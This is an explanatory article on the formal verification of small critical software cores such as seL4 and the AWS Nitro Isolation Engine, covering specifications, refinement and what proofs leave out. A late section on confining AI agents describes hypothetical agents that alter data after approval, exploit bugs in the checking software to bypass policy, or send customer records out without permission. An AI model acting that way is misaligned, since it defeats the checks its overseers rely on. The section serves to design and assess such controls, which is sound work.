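# Formal verification of small critical software cores, and the limits of specification

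## What a proof about a program establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets a precise description of what it must do. Engineers apply it mainly to small pieces of software that much else depends on, such as the innermost part of an operating system or a cryptographic routine. Most software is only tested, which means that its developers run it on a selection of inputs and compare the results with the ones they expect. A proof starts from the text of the program and covers every input, much as algebra shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² for all numbers without trying any.

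The paper *seL4*, which reports the verification of an operating-system kernel, illustrates the difference between testing and proof with one line of code. If x is less than y, the line sets z to x/y; otherwise it sets z to y/x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, execute all of the code and take both branches, so the testing is complete by the usual measure of coverage. But the line divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1, or when x is −1 and y is 0. Any tester would find those cases in a single line, but nobody can be sure of finding every such case in thousands of lines.

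A proof can give that assurance, but only for the executions that the model admits. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) includes this qualification in its definition, which requires the property to hold for all such executions. The model is the mathematical account of how the program runs, so the proof no longer applies where a real machine departs from it.

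### Specifications and satisfaction

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, with the conditions under which it must do it. For a program that takes an input x and returns a result f(x), it needs two ingredients. One is the precondition P, the set of inputs for which the program has to work. The other is a relation S, a set of pairs that matches each input with the results that count as acceptable. The program satisfies the specification when

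for every x in P, the pair (x, f(x)) is in S.

Engineers call this property functional correctness. In *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*, Meyer and Weber (2025) derive a theory of programming from one such relation and one such set. In their square root example, S contains the pairs whose second number squared equals the first, up to rounding. Both 2 and −2 are acceptable results for 4, so S has to be a relation, which can pair one input with several results. No real number has a negative square, so P has to exclude negative numbers, or no program could satisfy the specification.

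A program can return nonsense or crash on inputs outside P and still satisfy the formula. Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013) stress this to programmers learning to verify C code in *Specification and Proof of Programs with Frama-C*. The formula also assumes that f(x) exists, meaning that the program finishes. Total correctness includes a proof that it does, while partial correctness guarantees an acceptable result only if the program finishes.

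A proof that a program satisfies its specification starts from the program text and the precondition and reaches its conclusion in steps, each of which applies a fixed logical rule. A proof checker is a program that goes through a finished proof and accepts or rejects it.

### The absolute value of a 32-bit integer

A function for the absolute value, written in C, takes two lines:

```
int abs(int x) {
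  if (x >= 0) return x;
  return -x;
}
```

The obvious claim is that the result is never negative. P is then the set of all 32-bit integers, and S contains every pair whose second member is zero or more. A proof attempt follows the two branches of the code. If x is at least 0, the function returns x, so the claim holds. If x is below 0, it returns −x, which is positive in ordinary arithmetic. But 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so negating the lowest of them, INT_MIN in C, gives a number too large to fit. The second branch therefore requires x to be greater than INT_MIN. P does not guarantee this, so the proof fails for that one input out of about four billion.

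Automatic tools get stuck at the same place. CppVerify, a small verifier for C++, rejects this claim and reports INT_MIN as a counterexample, according to *Your first verified function*, a chapter in its manual. The fault also exists in Java's standard library, where the absolute value of the lowest integer is that same negative integer, according to *add Math.absExact*, an OpenJDK proposal to extend the library. Random testing is unlikely to find it, because only about one in 4,300 batches of a million random inputs would contain INT_MIN.

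Two repairs are available. Kosmatov and colleagues add the precondition x > INT_MIN, which leaves the code alone but requires anyone who proves something about a caller to show that it never passes INT_MIN. In their later example, a function that returns the larger of two absolute values, the programmer can show this only by giving that function the same precondition for both of its inputs, so its own callers must then meet the requirement. OpenJDK's developers instead changed the code by adding a function, absExact, which stops with an error on the lowest integer, as its specification prescribes. The failed proof does not settle which repair is better, because that depends on what the callers can guarantee about their inputs to the function.

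### Three ways of obtaining a proof

Bounded model checking requires the least human effort. The user writes the property into the code as an assertion, a condition that must be true at that point, and sets a limit n on how often each loop may repeat. The tool unrolls the loops n times and translates all paths through the program into a formula that has a solution exactly when some path violates the property. An automatic solver then searches for a solution. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a solution describes a concrete failing run. If none exists, the program is safe up to n repetitions, which is a full proof only when no loop can run longer; otherwise the verdict is "unknown". *CBMC* (2023), a guide to a checker for C programs, includes a loop whose violated assertion is found with a limit of two but not with a limit of one. The technique is most useful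 for finding faults. *Kani* (2026), on a checker for Rust, reports eleven bugs that testing had missed in four production codebases.

Dafny, Verus and SPARK work on annotated programs. Dafny is a language of its own, Verus handles Rust, and SPARK is a subset of Ada. The programmer writes a precondition and a postcondition (the relation S) beside each function. From these and the code, the tool computes a set of logical conditions that together imply that the code satisfies its specification, and passes them to a solver. The solver does most of the proving, and according to the Verus tutorial it should prove many simple properties without help. Loops usually require the programmer to supply an invariant, a statement that is true when the loop begins and remains true after every round. In an example from an article on the Dafny website, a program finds the integer square root of N by starting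 with r = 0 and adding 1 as long as (r + 1)² ≤ N. Its postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². Dafny cannot verify this until someone adds the invariant r² ≤ N. The invariant is true at the start, since 0 ≤ N, and it stays true because the program adds 1 only after checking that the next square does not exceed N. The loop ends when N < (r + 1)², which is the other half of the postcondition. When a proof attempt fails, the programmer has to work out whether the specification is wrong, the code is wrong or an annotation is missing.

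Interactive proof assistants, the best known being Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, leave more of the argument to the user. The user states a theorem and proves it with commands called tactics, each of which reduces the current goal to simpler ones. These systems have automation too, but *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, 2026) observes that they generally require more explicit proof work than Dafny does. In return, the user can prove properties of any kind, over an unlimited number of cases.

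Freer and Subramanian's lecture notes *Lean* (2026) give a toy example from access control. A function takes a list of decisions, each "allow" or "deny". It returns "deny" if the list is empty or begins with "deny"; if the list begins with "allow", it checks the rest in the same way. The theorem is that the function returns "deny" for any list containing a "deny". The proof is by induction on the entries before that "deny". If there are none, the function returns "deny" immediately. If there are some, the first is either a "deny", so the function returns "deny", or an "allow", so the function moves on to a list with one fewer entry before the "deny", for which the theorem already holds. The proof covers lists of every length, which a tool that only unrolls loops to a fixed limit cannot do.

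### Refinement

People usually prove thousands of lines of code against an abstract specification in stages, using refinement. In Meyer and Weber's definition, a description q refines a description p if q accepts at least the inputs that p accepts and, on those inputs, allows only results that p allows. A program that always returns the non-negative square root refines the specification that permits either root. Java's absExact refines the specification "for x > INT_MIN, return the absolute value", because it gives the same results for those inputs and also has a defined outcome for INT_MIN. A program satisfies a specification if the program refines it, and *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhacements* (2016) defines correctness this way.

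Refinement is transitive, so if a team proves that a detailed design refines the specification and that the code refines the design, it can conclude that the code refines the specification. The seL4 proof has this two-stage form. An operating system keeps running without delivering a final result, so the team compares the code with an abstract description step by step. The team defines which states of the code correspond to which states of the abstract description, then shows that whenever the code takes a step from a corresponding state, the abstract description allows a matching step, and both steps end in corresponding states.

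### Finding a proof and checking one

Finding the invariant r² ≤ N takes an idea, but checking it takes only two lines of algebra. Throughout the field, proofs are harder to find than to check. Someone looking for a proof faces many possible next steps at every point, and, as Freer and Subramanian note, the existence of a proof doesn't guarantee that automation will find it. In a finished proof those choices have already been made, so the checker only has to compare each step with the rule it applies.

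Proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it. In Lean, tactics and other automation produce a complete record of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that record regardless of how it was produced. Lean's reference kernel has about 8,000 lines, and a separate checker written in another language can check the same proof again. The search for a proof therefore need not be reliable, which is useful now that language models write proofs. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) cites a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from Verus projects on which the best combination of model and software agent solved over 80%.

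Solver-based tools benefit less, because their users normally accept the solver's result without checking it. Most of the effort to verify Rust's standard library uses Kani. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) lists the components that this effort has to trust: the translation from Rust into the checker's input format, the checker, and the solvers it uses. Together they contain much more code than a kernel of 8,000 lines.

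### What remains trusted

The trusted computing base is everything unproved that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the proof checker and the specification. A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which turns that code into machine instructions, and on the hardware that executes them. In its original proof, the seL4 team also assumed that the kernel's hand-written assembly code and start-up code were correct.

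The mathematical model of the programming language is easier to overlook. Rust has no ratified formal specification, and *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* warns that a later change to the language's rules could invalidate proofs that are sound today. Participants in that effort tested their models of 565 specialised processor operations with random inputs instead of proving them correct, and found two bugs. Preconditions can also end up in the trusted base. If the programmer records one only in an English comment, the proof does not establish that callers respect it.

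Better tools do less to protect the specification than any of the other components. Freer and Subramanian use the term "specification risk" for the risk that a formal statement differs from what its author meant, and their own access-control function is an example. Given a list that contains only "allow", the function skips each entry, reaches the empty list and returns "deny". It therefore denies every request, even though the theorem about it is true and Lean's kernel accepts the proof. Kosmatov and colleagues construct a similar example deliberately. They specify the maximum of two integers as a result at least as large as both, and a function that always returns the largest possible integer satisfies that specification. The value of any proof thus depends on whether the specification captures what the people responsible wanted.

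Whether a proof is worth the effort also matters. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (2025) reports that the work had by then revealed no confirmed safety bug, but had proved that certain functions meet expert-reviewed specifications. This can be read as further evidence that the library was already sound, but it doesn't show what the same hours of testing and review would have achieved.

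## Separating out a core small enough to prove

A proof is easiest to justify where a small amount of code determines whether a very damaging failure can happen. Few systems start out that way, so engineers usually have to restructure them first by separating out a core, the small part that enforces a critical property. They then prove only the core.

A hypervisor, for example, lets several virtual machines share one physical computer. In a cloud data centre these machines may belong to competing companies, so the critical property is that none of them can read or change another's private data. Engineers first look for all the code that could violate this property. In a conventional hypervisor that is nearly all of it, because the scheduler and device drivers have the same full access to the hardware as the code that manages memory, and a bug in any of them can expose one customer's memory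 to another. The engineers then move most of the code to a lower privilege level of the processor, where the hardware stops it from touching protected memory. This code must still do things like give memory to a new virtual machine, so the remaining core offers it a short, fixed list of requests and checks each one before acting.

The guarantee for the whole system follows by induction from three facts:

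- The property holds when the system starts.
- If the property holds before the core handles a request, it also holds afterwards, whatever the request is.
- Nothing outside the core can change the parts of the machine on which the property depends.

Most of the proof work goes into the statement about requests. It has to cover malformed and hostile requests, but proving it requires no knowledge of the code that sends them. (Confidentiality requires comparing two possible runs instead of checking a condition on one state, but the argument has the same structure.) In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, into a small core and a set of untrusted services so that they could prove security properties of the entire hypervisor by verifying the core alone.

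Privilege levels restrict only the code that runs on the processor. Network cards and many other devices read and write memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or hijacked driver can make its device copy memory that the driver cannot reach. The usual remedy is an IOMMU, hardware that limits each device to the memory assigned to it. The core has to control the IOMMU's settings. Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure* (2026) describes how NOVA, a small hypervisor, gained this protection on AMD machines. Harold Byun, the head of the company that develops NOVA, told the site that drivers make up much of every operating system and are usually its lowest-quality software. Drivers are therefore the code engineers most want to keep out of the core, but moving them out achieves little if their devices can still reach all of memory.

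### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that contains only the functions that need full hardware privilege. It runs threads, manages address spaces and passes messages between processes. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary processes. A process can act on an object, such as a region of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a token that names the object and lists the holder's rights over it. The kernel stores all capabilities in its own memory, where no process can forge or alter them.

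Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The team designed the kernel and its proof together, and some of the most important design choices were about which work to leave to other software.

Memory allocation is an example. When the system starts, the kernel gives the first user process capabilities for all the free memory. That process decides how to divide it. To create a thread, say, it calls the kernel to turn one region into a thread object. The proof has to show that the new object fits inside the region and that nothing still refers to what the region held before, but it doesn't have to show that the allocation is sensible.

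The team also kept concurrency out of the kernel as far as it could. Two sequences of ten instructions can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof about concurrent code has to account for all of them. The verified kernel runs on a single processor core and keeps interrupts switched off while it handles a request. During long operations it checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points, where the team can show that the kernel's data are consistent. The team can therefore treat most kernel calls as one uninterrupted step.

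The programmers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language close enough to mathematics that a tool could translate the prototype into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They then wrote the C version by hand so that it would run fast, avoiding features that complicate reasoning about the code, such as pointers to local variables and goto statements.

The middle part of the resulting proof chain is the two-stage refinement from the abstract specification to the C code. The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does but not how the code does it. In the 2009 version, for example, it allowed the scheduler to pick any thread that was ready to run, while the C code picked one by priority, which refinement permits.

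*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team later extended the chain in both directions. Upwards, they proved that the abstract specification implies security properties, including confidentiality and integrity, which means that a process can change only what its capabilities permit. Without this link, a reader would have to study a long description of kernel calls and judge whether any combination of them could leak data. Downwards, they proved that the machine code does what the C code prescribes. They used a formal model of the processor to translate the machine code into logical functions, then used automatic tools to match each function with its C counterpart. They also verified a separate, faster route through the kernel for the most common kind of message, because systems built on a microkernel send messages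 constantly.

seL4's assumptions have changed less than its theorems. In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The proof about machine code removes the need to trust the compiler and linker, but only on some processor architectures. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the other assumptions remain. The hardware assumption includes correct cache management. Devices that access memory directly must be switched off, have trustworthy drivers or sit behind an IOMMU. The confidentiality theorem covers only the channels in the hardware model, so one process might still learn something about another from how long an operation takes.

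The seL4 developers argue that assumptions are not defects, because anyone deciding whether to trust the system can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This argument is convincing for 600 lines of assembly code, which an expert can read in a few days, but less so for the hardware, because a modern processor is far more complex than the kernel and users can rarely inspect its design.

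### The AWS Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines that run on its Nitro Hypervisor. The hypervisor had enforced isolation between customers since 2017, but it also contained device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and its developers had not designed it for formal verification. In December 2025 AWS announced that it had moved the isolation logic into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The engine became generally available in June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, where it is always on.

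Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the design to John Rushby, who coined the term "separation kernel" in 1981. Such a kernel enforces isolation and leaves other software to decide what to isolate and which virtual machine to run. At AWS, the larger hypervisor still makes those decisions, and it creates virtual machines, allocates their resources, schedules them and moves them between servers. But it now runs with fewer privileges and can no longer read or write a customer's memory or processor registers. It has to send a request to the isolation engine for any operation that touches a virtual machine's state.

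The engine is a Rust program that runs beneath the hypervisor. It controls the virtual machines' memory, processor register state, and input and output devices (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, identifies the second-stage translation tables as the decisive mechanism for memory. An operating system inside a virtual machine works with addresses that look physical, and the processor uses these tables to convert them into real physical addresses. If the tables have no entry leading to a page of memory, the virtual machine cannot address that page. Suppose a bug in the hypervisor causes it to request that customer B be given a page that still holds customer A's private data. The engine has to reject the request, and after A's machine has shut down, it has to erase the page before B can have it.

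AWS's proof, also in Isabelle/HOL, has two parts. One establishes total correctness for each operation it covers, which here also rules out crashes and invalid memory accesses. To make this feasible, the engineers wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust and gave that subset an exact meaning in logic. Their method works backwards through the code and computes the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which the code finishes in a state that satisfies the postcondition. For the absolute-value function discussed earlier, that condition is x > INT_MIN. If P is the precondition in the specification, Q the postcondition and wp(code, Q) the weakest precondition, what remains to prove is

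P ⇒ wp(code, Q).

Amazon Science gives an example in which a virtual processor sends the engine a request to switch it on. A processor must already be on to send a request, so the engine returns an error code meaning "already on". The specification also requires that the rest of the system stay unchanged. Much of the specification's value comes from this requirement, because it rules out a function that returns the right code but also alters another customer's memory.

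The other part of the proof concerns confidentiality and integrity. The team wrote a more abstract specification in which each request is a single step, and connected it to the detailed specification by refinement. It then proved that operations on one virtual machine don't affect another's private state. For confidentiality, it proved a form of noninterference, the property that one party's secrets don't affect what another can observe, with exceptions for information the design deliberately releases.

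Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and Amazon Science reported 330,000 at the June 2026 release. Mulligan, Amazon Science and Saidi don't give the number of lines of Rust. That number is hard to estimate from the size of the proof because much of the text consists of specifications, including one of the processor architecture, according to AWS's *Isabelle/HOL*.

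The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's announcement claimed correctness "for all operations", but Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a narrower list in a talk at a 2026 conference on theorem proving. They listed the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management for them, some utility requests, and part of the code that responds when a virtual machine makes an invalid memory access. The team still had to verify the virtual interrupt controller and the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage hardware. Device management is a significant gap because of what devices with direct memory access can do. InfoQ's (2026) description of the engine as providing "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines" is accurate only for the operations on that list.

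Saidi lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions, so this proof covers only the source code. seL4's proof extends to the machine code on some processors. Outsiders can also check less of AWS's work. Anyone can download seL4's code and run its proofs through the checker. AWS has published its general proof library, but in June 2026 it was still planning to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs. Until they do, the evidence that the proof exists and has the stated scope is AWS's own account.

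### Which components suit the method

Both cores are small, but a low line count alone does not make a proof feasible. In a kernel, almost every function relies on data structures that other functions modify, so the team has to show that each operation keeps those structures valid for all the others. A thousand lines of tightly connected code can therefore be harder to prove correct than several thousand lines of independent routines.

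The interface has to be stable, because changing what a request means invalidates the proofs about it and possibly those about its callers. Leaving policy outside the core also helps, because AWS can change how it schedules virtual machines, and a company that uses seL4 can replace its file system, without redoing the core's proof. New features in the core require new proof work. Klein and colleagues kept seL4's proof up to date as the kernel evolved, and Saidi commits AWS to doing the same.

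Concurrency can make a component too hard to verify unless the designers confine the concurrency. The seL4 team could restrict its verified kernel to one processor core, but Graviton5 has 192 cores and customers pay to use them all at once. AWS's engineers therefore proved the engine's locks and other coordination code separately, with two more tools, Iris and Verus. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, describes the general strategy of proving each module independently and then composing the results. An error could lie in the connection between the proofs about locks and the main proof in Isabelle/HOL, but Amazon Science leaves the treatment of concurrent code to a later article. Li and colleagues also verified a core that runs on several processors, so concurrency need not prevent a proof.

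The core also needs a criterion of correctness that doesn't depend on the code. "No operation on B's machine changes A's private memory" is one, because a customer who has never seen the program can understand it and agree that it is desirable. The detailed specifications are less independent. The one for switching on a virtual processor is long partly because it has to account for several other error checks that the code performs first. Engineers who derive such a specification from the program can easily carry over the program's mistakes. Both teams reduced this risk by proving that their detailed specifications imply simple security properties. A component that ranks search results has no comparable criterion, so a proof about it could establish little more than that it follows its own formula.

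Finally, the core must be able to contain failures in the code outside it. This works for isolation because the hypervisor can schedule a virtual machine without seeing its data. Containment works badly when the untrusted code needs what the core protects. A payroll program has to read salaries to calculate them, so no kernel can prevent it from calculating them wrongly. Containment also depends on which property is being protected. A faulty Nitro Hypervisor cannot read a customer's memory through the operations the proof covers, but it can still fail to run the customer's machine, because it does the scheduling.

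### Putting a core around an AI agent

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and conventional software carries them out. Nobody can write a complete specification of the model's behaviour, but engineers can treat the model as untrusted code outside a verified core. Two papers from 2026 formalise this approach.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes verifying the framework that sits between an AI model and the outside world. An abstract state machine describes which actions are safe in which states, and a proof in Dafny shows that the framework refines this description. Because the proof covers every action the model could emit, it does not depend on the model's training, capability or strategy, just as the proof of a hypervisor core does not depend on why a request is made. The result holds only if everything the model does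 to the outside world passes through the framework's interface, a condition the paper calls effect exclusivity. A tool takes the framework's source code and produces the Dafny program and its proof. If a company keeps running the original source, the translation is part of the trusted computing base.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) sets out a similar condition in more detail. The agent submits requests, which may come with proofs, and a component called the Airlock selects which ones run. The paper assumes that nothing else the agent does, whether through files, network connections or shared memory, changes the protected system. It also assumes that each tool receives only an input that was fixed when the call began. Otherwise an agent could submit a harmless request, wait for approval, and then alter the data while the tool was running. In the paper's typical setup for meeting these assumptions,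 the agent runs in a container or lightweight virtual machine without access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. It can connect over the network only to the model's provider, and only if the contract allows it.

Both guarantees therefore rest on isolation that the papers do not prove. A container relies on its host's operating-system kernel, usually Linux, which has millions of lines of unverified code. A verified hypervisor or microkernel could replace part of this assumption with a theorem, but someone would still have to show that the theorem guarantees the specific isolation the agent framework needs.

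Companies can already download products that use the same division without a proof of the core. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes an AWS runtime that runs agents' scripts in a language with no built-in access to the operating system. Each operation must go through the runtime, which first checks it against rules in Cedar, AWS's policy language. Strands Box, another AWS tool, confines the agent with the operating system's own sandbox and sends its commands, code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) reports that Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, says it has more code to trust, including complex interpreters, than the alternatives, and that a bug there could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS relies on Rust, testing and fuzzing (running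 the code on large numbers of generated inputs) to find such bugs. A core this large and complex would be much harder to prove than seL4.

### A correct core can enforce a bad policy

Separating policy from mechanism makes the proof possible but leaves the policy outside it. In seL4, the policy is the distribution of capabilities. If an engineer gives a network driver a capability for the memory that holds the encryption keys, the kernel will let the driver read the keys, as its specification prescribes. The confidentiality theorems apply to systems whose capabilities keep the parties apart, so they do not protect against this mistake. The project also warns in its summary that users may expect things of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture. Similarly, the Nitro Isolation Engine cannot help a customer who leaves a database open to the internet, because the data then leave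 through a channel the customer opened.

Strands Box shows how small such a mistake can be. Its checkpoints share a history of the agent's actions, so a company can write a rule that blocks web requests after the agent has read a file from a customer data directory. But the configuration file can also give the agent direct access to chosen files, which the operating system then reads and writes without going through the policy engine. If someone gives the agent direct access to the customer directory this way, reading it won't trigger the rule. A proof that the engine applies every rule correctly would not reveal the problem.

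The risk grows when software also drafts the policy. In December 2026, AWS announced Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against rules. According to Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*, it enforces the rules outside the agent's environment so that the agent cannot bypass them. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that the service drafts these rules from a company's procedures and security standards, and infers others from its agents' past actions. If an agent has been sending customer records to an outside contractor without permission, the inferred rules may permit this, and the service would then be applying its rules correctly when it approved every further transfer.

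## What a specification can say, and what each kind of statement lets through

A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification. The proof's value depends on which other programs also satisfy that specification, because the proof does not rule them out.

Suppose a team wants a sorting function that turns [3,1,2] into [1,2,3] and writes the postcondition "the output is ordered", meaning that no element is larger than a later one:

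for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j].

Suppose the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order. For the input [3,1,2], the result [1,2,3] meets this condition, but so do [5,5] and the empty list, which has no elements that could be out of order. A function that always returns the empty list therefore satisfies the specification. The usual repair is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, so that every value occurs as often in the output as in the input. The only ordered permutation of [3,1,2] is [1,2,3], so the specification now allows one result for this input.

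A specification that requires a sorting function to return its input's elements in order allows more than one output when the elements are records with equal keys. If a clinic sorts its patients by urgency and two are equally urgent, either may come first, although the clinic may want the one who arrived earlier to do so. Adding the condition that records with equal keys keep their input order leaves only one correct output. The specification still doesn't limit running time or memory. A function could satisfy it by generating permutations until it finds the right one, which takes at most 6 attempts for three elements but up to 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) traces this to refinement, which treats programs as black boxes with inputs and outputs and so cannot distinguish one correct sorting algorithm from another.

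### No runtime errors

The least demanding kind of statement concerns crashes and similar faults:

for every x in P, no run of the program on x reaches an error state.

A specification can state that a program never reaches an error state. Error states usually include division by zero and out-of-bounds array access. Engineers have to write very little, because the programming language's definition largely determines what counts as an error. This kind of statement suits a parser for files or network packets, where an out-of-bounds write can let an attacker take over the machine.

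A sorting function that returns [3,1,2] unchanged satisfies a specification that requires only the absence of runtime errors. Java's absolute-value function satisfies it too, even though it returns a negative number for the lowest integer, because Java defines that result as an ordinary value. A proof of functional correctness normally includes the absence of runtime errors. For example, Klein, Andronick and colleagues list the absence of undefined behaviour and buffer overflows among the consequences of seL4's refinement proof in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*.

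### Invariants

The earlier induction argument for a hypervisor core rests on an invariant of the system's state. If s₀ is the initial state and s → s′ means that one operation leads from s to s′, the invariant Inv must satisfy

Inv(s₀), and whenever s → s′, Inv(s) implies Inv(s′).

An invariant suits a core that protects something for as long as it runs, regardless of which requests arrive or in what order. One of seL4's invariants concerns a policy that sets each party's maximum rights. Klein and colleagues proved that if no party exceeds its maximum before a kernel call, none exceeds it afterwards, provided that the policy does not let one party hand rights to another. But a kernel that rejects every request would also preserve this invariant, because its state would never change.

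An invariant's effect also depends on when it has to be true. Jaeger and Hardin specify an airlock whose two doors must never both be open, using the B method, which requires an invariant to hold before and after each operation but not during it. Their operation for opening the first door contains a hidden condition. When this condition is met, the operation also opens the second door, waits, and locks it again before finishing. The program passes the proof even though both doors are open during the wait. To exclude this behavior, the specification would also have to cover the intermediate states.

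### Round-trip laws

Some functions come in pairs, one of which undoes the other. Compression and decompression are such a pair, as are encryption and decryption, or saving a document and loading it. The natural law for compression is

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x.

The law is attractive because nobody has to describe the compressed data. In *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming* (2026), Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, reported that the main theorem about lean-zip, a compression library that an AI system translated into Lean, has this form for inputs under one gibibyte.

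The law decompress(compress(x)) = x holds even if both functions return their input unchanged. In that case, compress turns [3,1,2] into [3,1,2], which is no smaller and which a program expecting a ZIP file could not read. The law therefore guarantees neither compression nor conformity to a file format. It also doesn't restrict how decompress treats data that compress never produces, such as a damaged or malicious download.

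A program can even satisfy the law without any proof about the compressor. Senjak and Hofmann (2016), in *An implementation of Deflate in Coq*, describe a wrapper that decompresses each result immediately and compares it with the original. The wrapper stores the compressed version if the two match and the original if they don't, with a mark showing which it stored. The data come back intact even if the compressor is faulty, as long as both functions finish and the decompressor gives the same answer later. Senjak and Hofmann object that this is not enough for archives, because in fifty years there may be no processor that can run the decompressor. They therefore specified the Deflate format itself, which ZIP and gzip use, as a relation between compressed streams and the data they represent, and proved their compression and decompression functions correct against it.

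The format specification excludes the two functions that do nothing, but it does not force a program to compress. Deflate permits blocks that contain the original data behind a short header. A program that writes only such blocks conforms to the format, satisfies the round-trip law and makes every file slightly larger. No lossless program could meet a requirement that the output always be shorter than the input. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed form. How well a program compresses typical files has to be measured.

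### Equality with a reference function

A team can also write a simple, slow function r that is easy to understand and require the fast program f to agree with it:

f(x) = r(x) for every x in P.

This suits cryptographic routines, because a published standard specifies the result for every input, while fast code for a particular processor may be written very differently from the standard.

De Moura's slogan for the approach is that an inefficient program is a specification. He wrote a short function that applies an operation to every element of a tree, then asked an AI system for a tail-recursive version and a proof that both compute the same result. The tail-recursive version tracks its position in an explicit data structure instead of through nested calls, which can exhaust memory on a very deep tree. The system returned 70 lines of code and proof. But the theorem requires only that the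 results are equal, not that the new function is tail-recursive, so de Moura's original function also satisfies it.

Any mistake in the reference function carries over to the program. Suppose a reference sort inserts each element into an ordered list but skips any value already there. It correctly turns [3,1,2] into [1,2,3], but it turns [3,1,3] into [1,3], and every program proved equal to it also loses duplicates. Requiring equality can also be too strict. If the reference keeps records with equal keys in their input order, a faster algorithm that swaps them can't be proved equal to it, even when their order doesn't matter.

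### Progress and termination

Conditions on results are of little use if no result ever arrives. Under partial correctness, a sorting function that loops forever satisfies any postcondition, so termination needs a statement of its own:

for every x in P, the run on x ends after finitely many steps.

The usual proof of termination uses a measure, a natural number that gets smaller at every step, which it cannot do forever. For the integer square root loop described earlier, N − r works as the measure, since r grows by 1 in each round and never exceeds N. For the tree function, De Moura's AI system had to find a less obvious measure, which adds 4 for every unvisited node and 1 or 3 for each entry on the stack.

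An operating system is not supposed to terminate, so the specification of a scheduler or a lock instead states that every request eventually receives a response. The seL4 team proved refinement step by step, using a method called forward simulation. This method does not in general preserve such progress properties, as *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) points out. Forward simulation shows that the code takes only permitted steps, but the code could do that without ever responding, so engineers have to prove progress separately. A server that answers every request with an error message satisfies the progress statement. So does one that takes a hundred years to answer, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

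### Resource bounds

A resource bound sets the deadline, or a limit on memory:

for every x in P, time(x) ≤ T(x) and memory(x) ≤ M(x).

Klein and colleagues give the example of a helicopter that may become unsafe to fly if its control software delivers a correct result too late. Execution time depends on the machine instructions and the processor, so the seL4 team uses a separate tool to analyse the machine code and calculate the longest time that kernel calls can take. Bounds on abstract steps are easier to prove but weaker. A limit on the number of comparisons rules out a sort that tries every permutation, but it does not translate directly into milliseconds.

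A function that always returns the empty list meets almost any resource bound, so such a bound is useful only together with a condition on results. An upper bound also permits any variation below it. If a specification allows a kernel call up to 20 microseconds, the call can take 10 when a secret bit is 0 and 20 when it is 1, and anyone who can time the call can learn the bit.

### Noninterference

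Confidentiality requires a different kind of formula. Write s₁ ~ s₂ if two starting states look the same to an observer, which means that they differ only in what the observer is not allowed to see. If out(s) is the outcome of running the program from s, noninterference requires that

whenever s₁ ~ s₂, also out(s₁) ~ out(s₂).

In the common version with public and secret variables, as in *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024), any two runs that start with the same public values must end with the same public values.

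The formula compares two runs because a single run cannot reveal a leak. Klein and colleagues discuss a program that sets a public variable v1 to 0 if the secret v2 is 1, and to 1 if v2 is 0. A run that ends with v1 = 0 looks ordinary. The leak shows only when that run is compared with a second one that starts with the same public data but a different secret and ends with v1 = 1. For all the other kinds of statement, one execution can be enough to show a violation.

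Noninterference suits separation kernels, hypervisors and cryptographic code. A kernel that never delivers any data to anyone satisfies it, so engineers combine it with a specification of what the kernel must do. A program can also leak a secret through whether it produces output at all, for example by looping forever if a secret bit is 1 and printing "done" otherwise. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) distinguishes two definitions of noninterference. The more common one, which is progress-insensitive, accepts this program. The progress-sensitive one also requires that if two runs differ only in their secrets, either both make progress or neither does, so it rejects the program.

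### Why refinement can lose confidentiality

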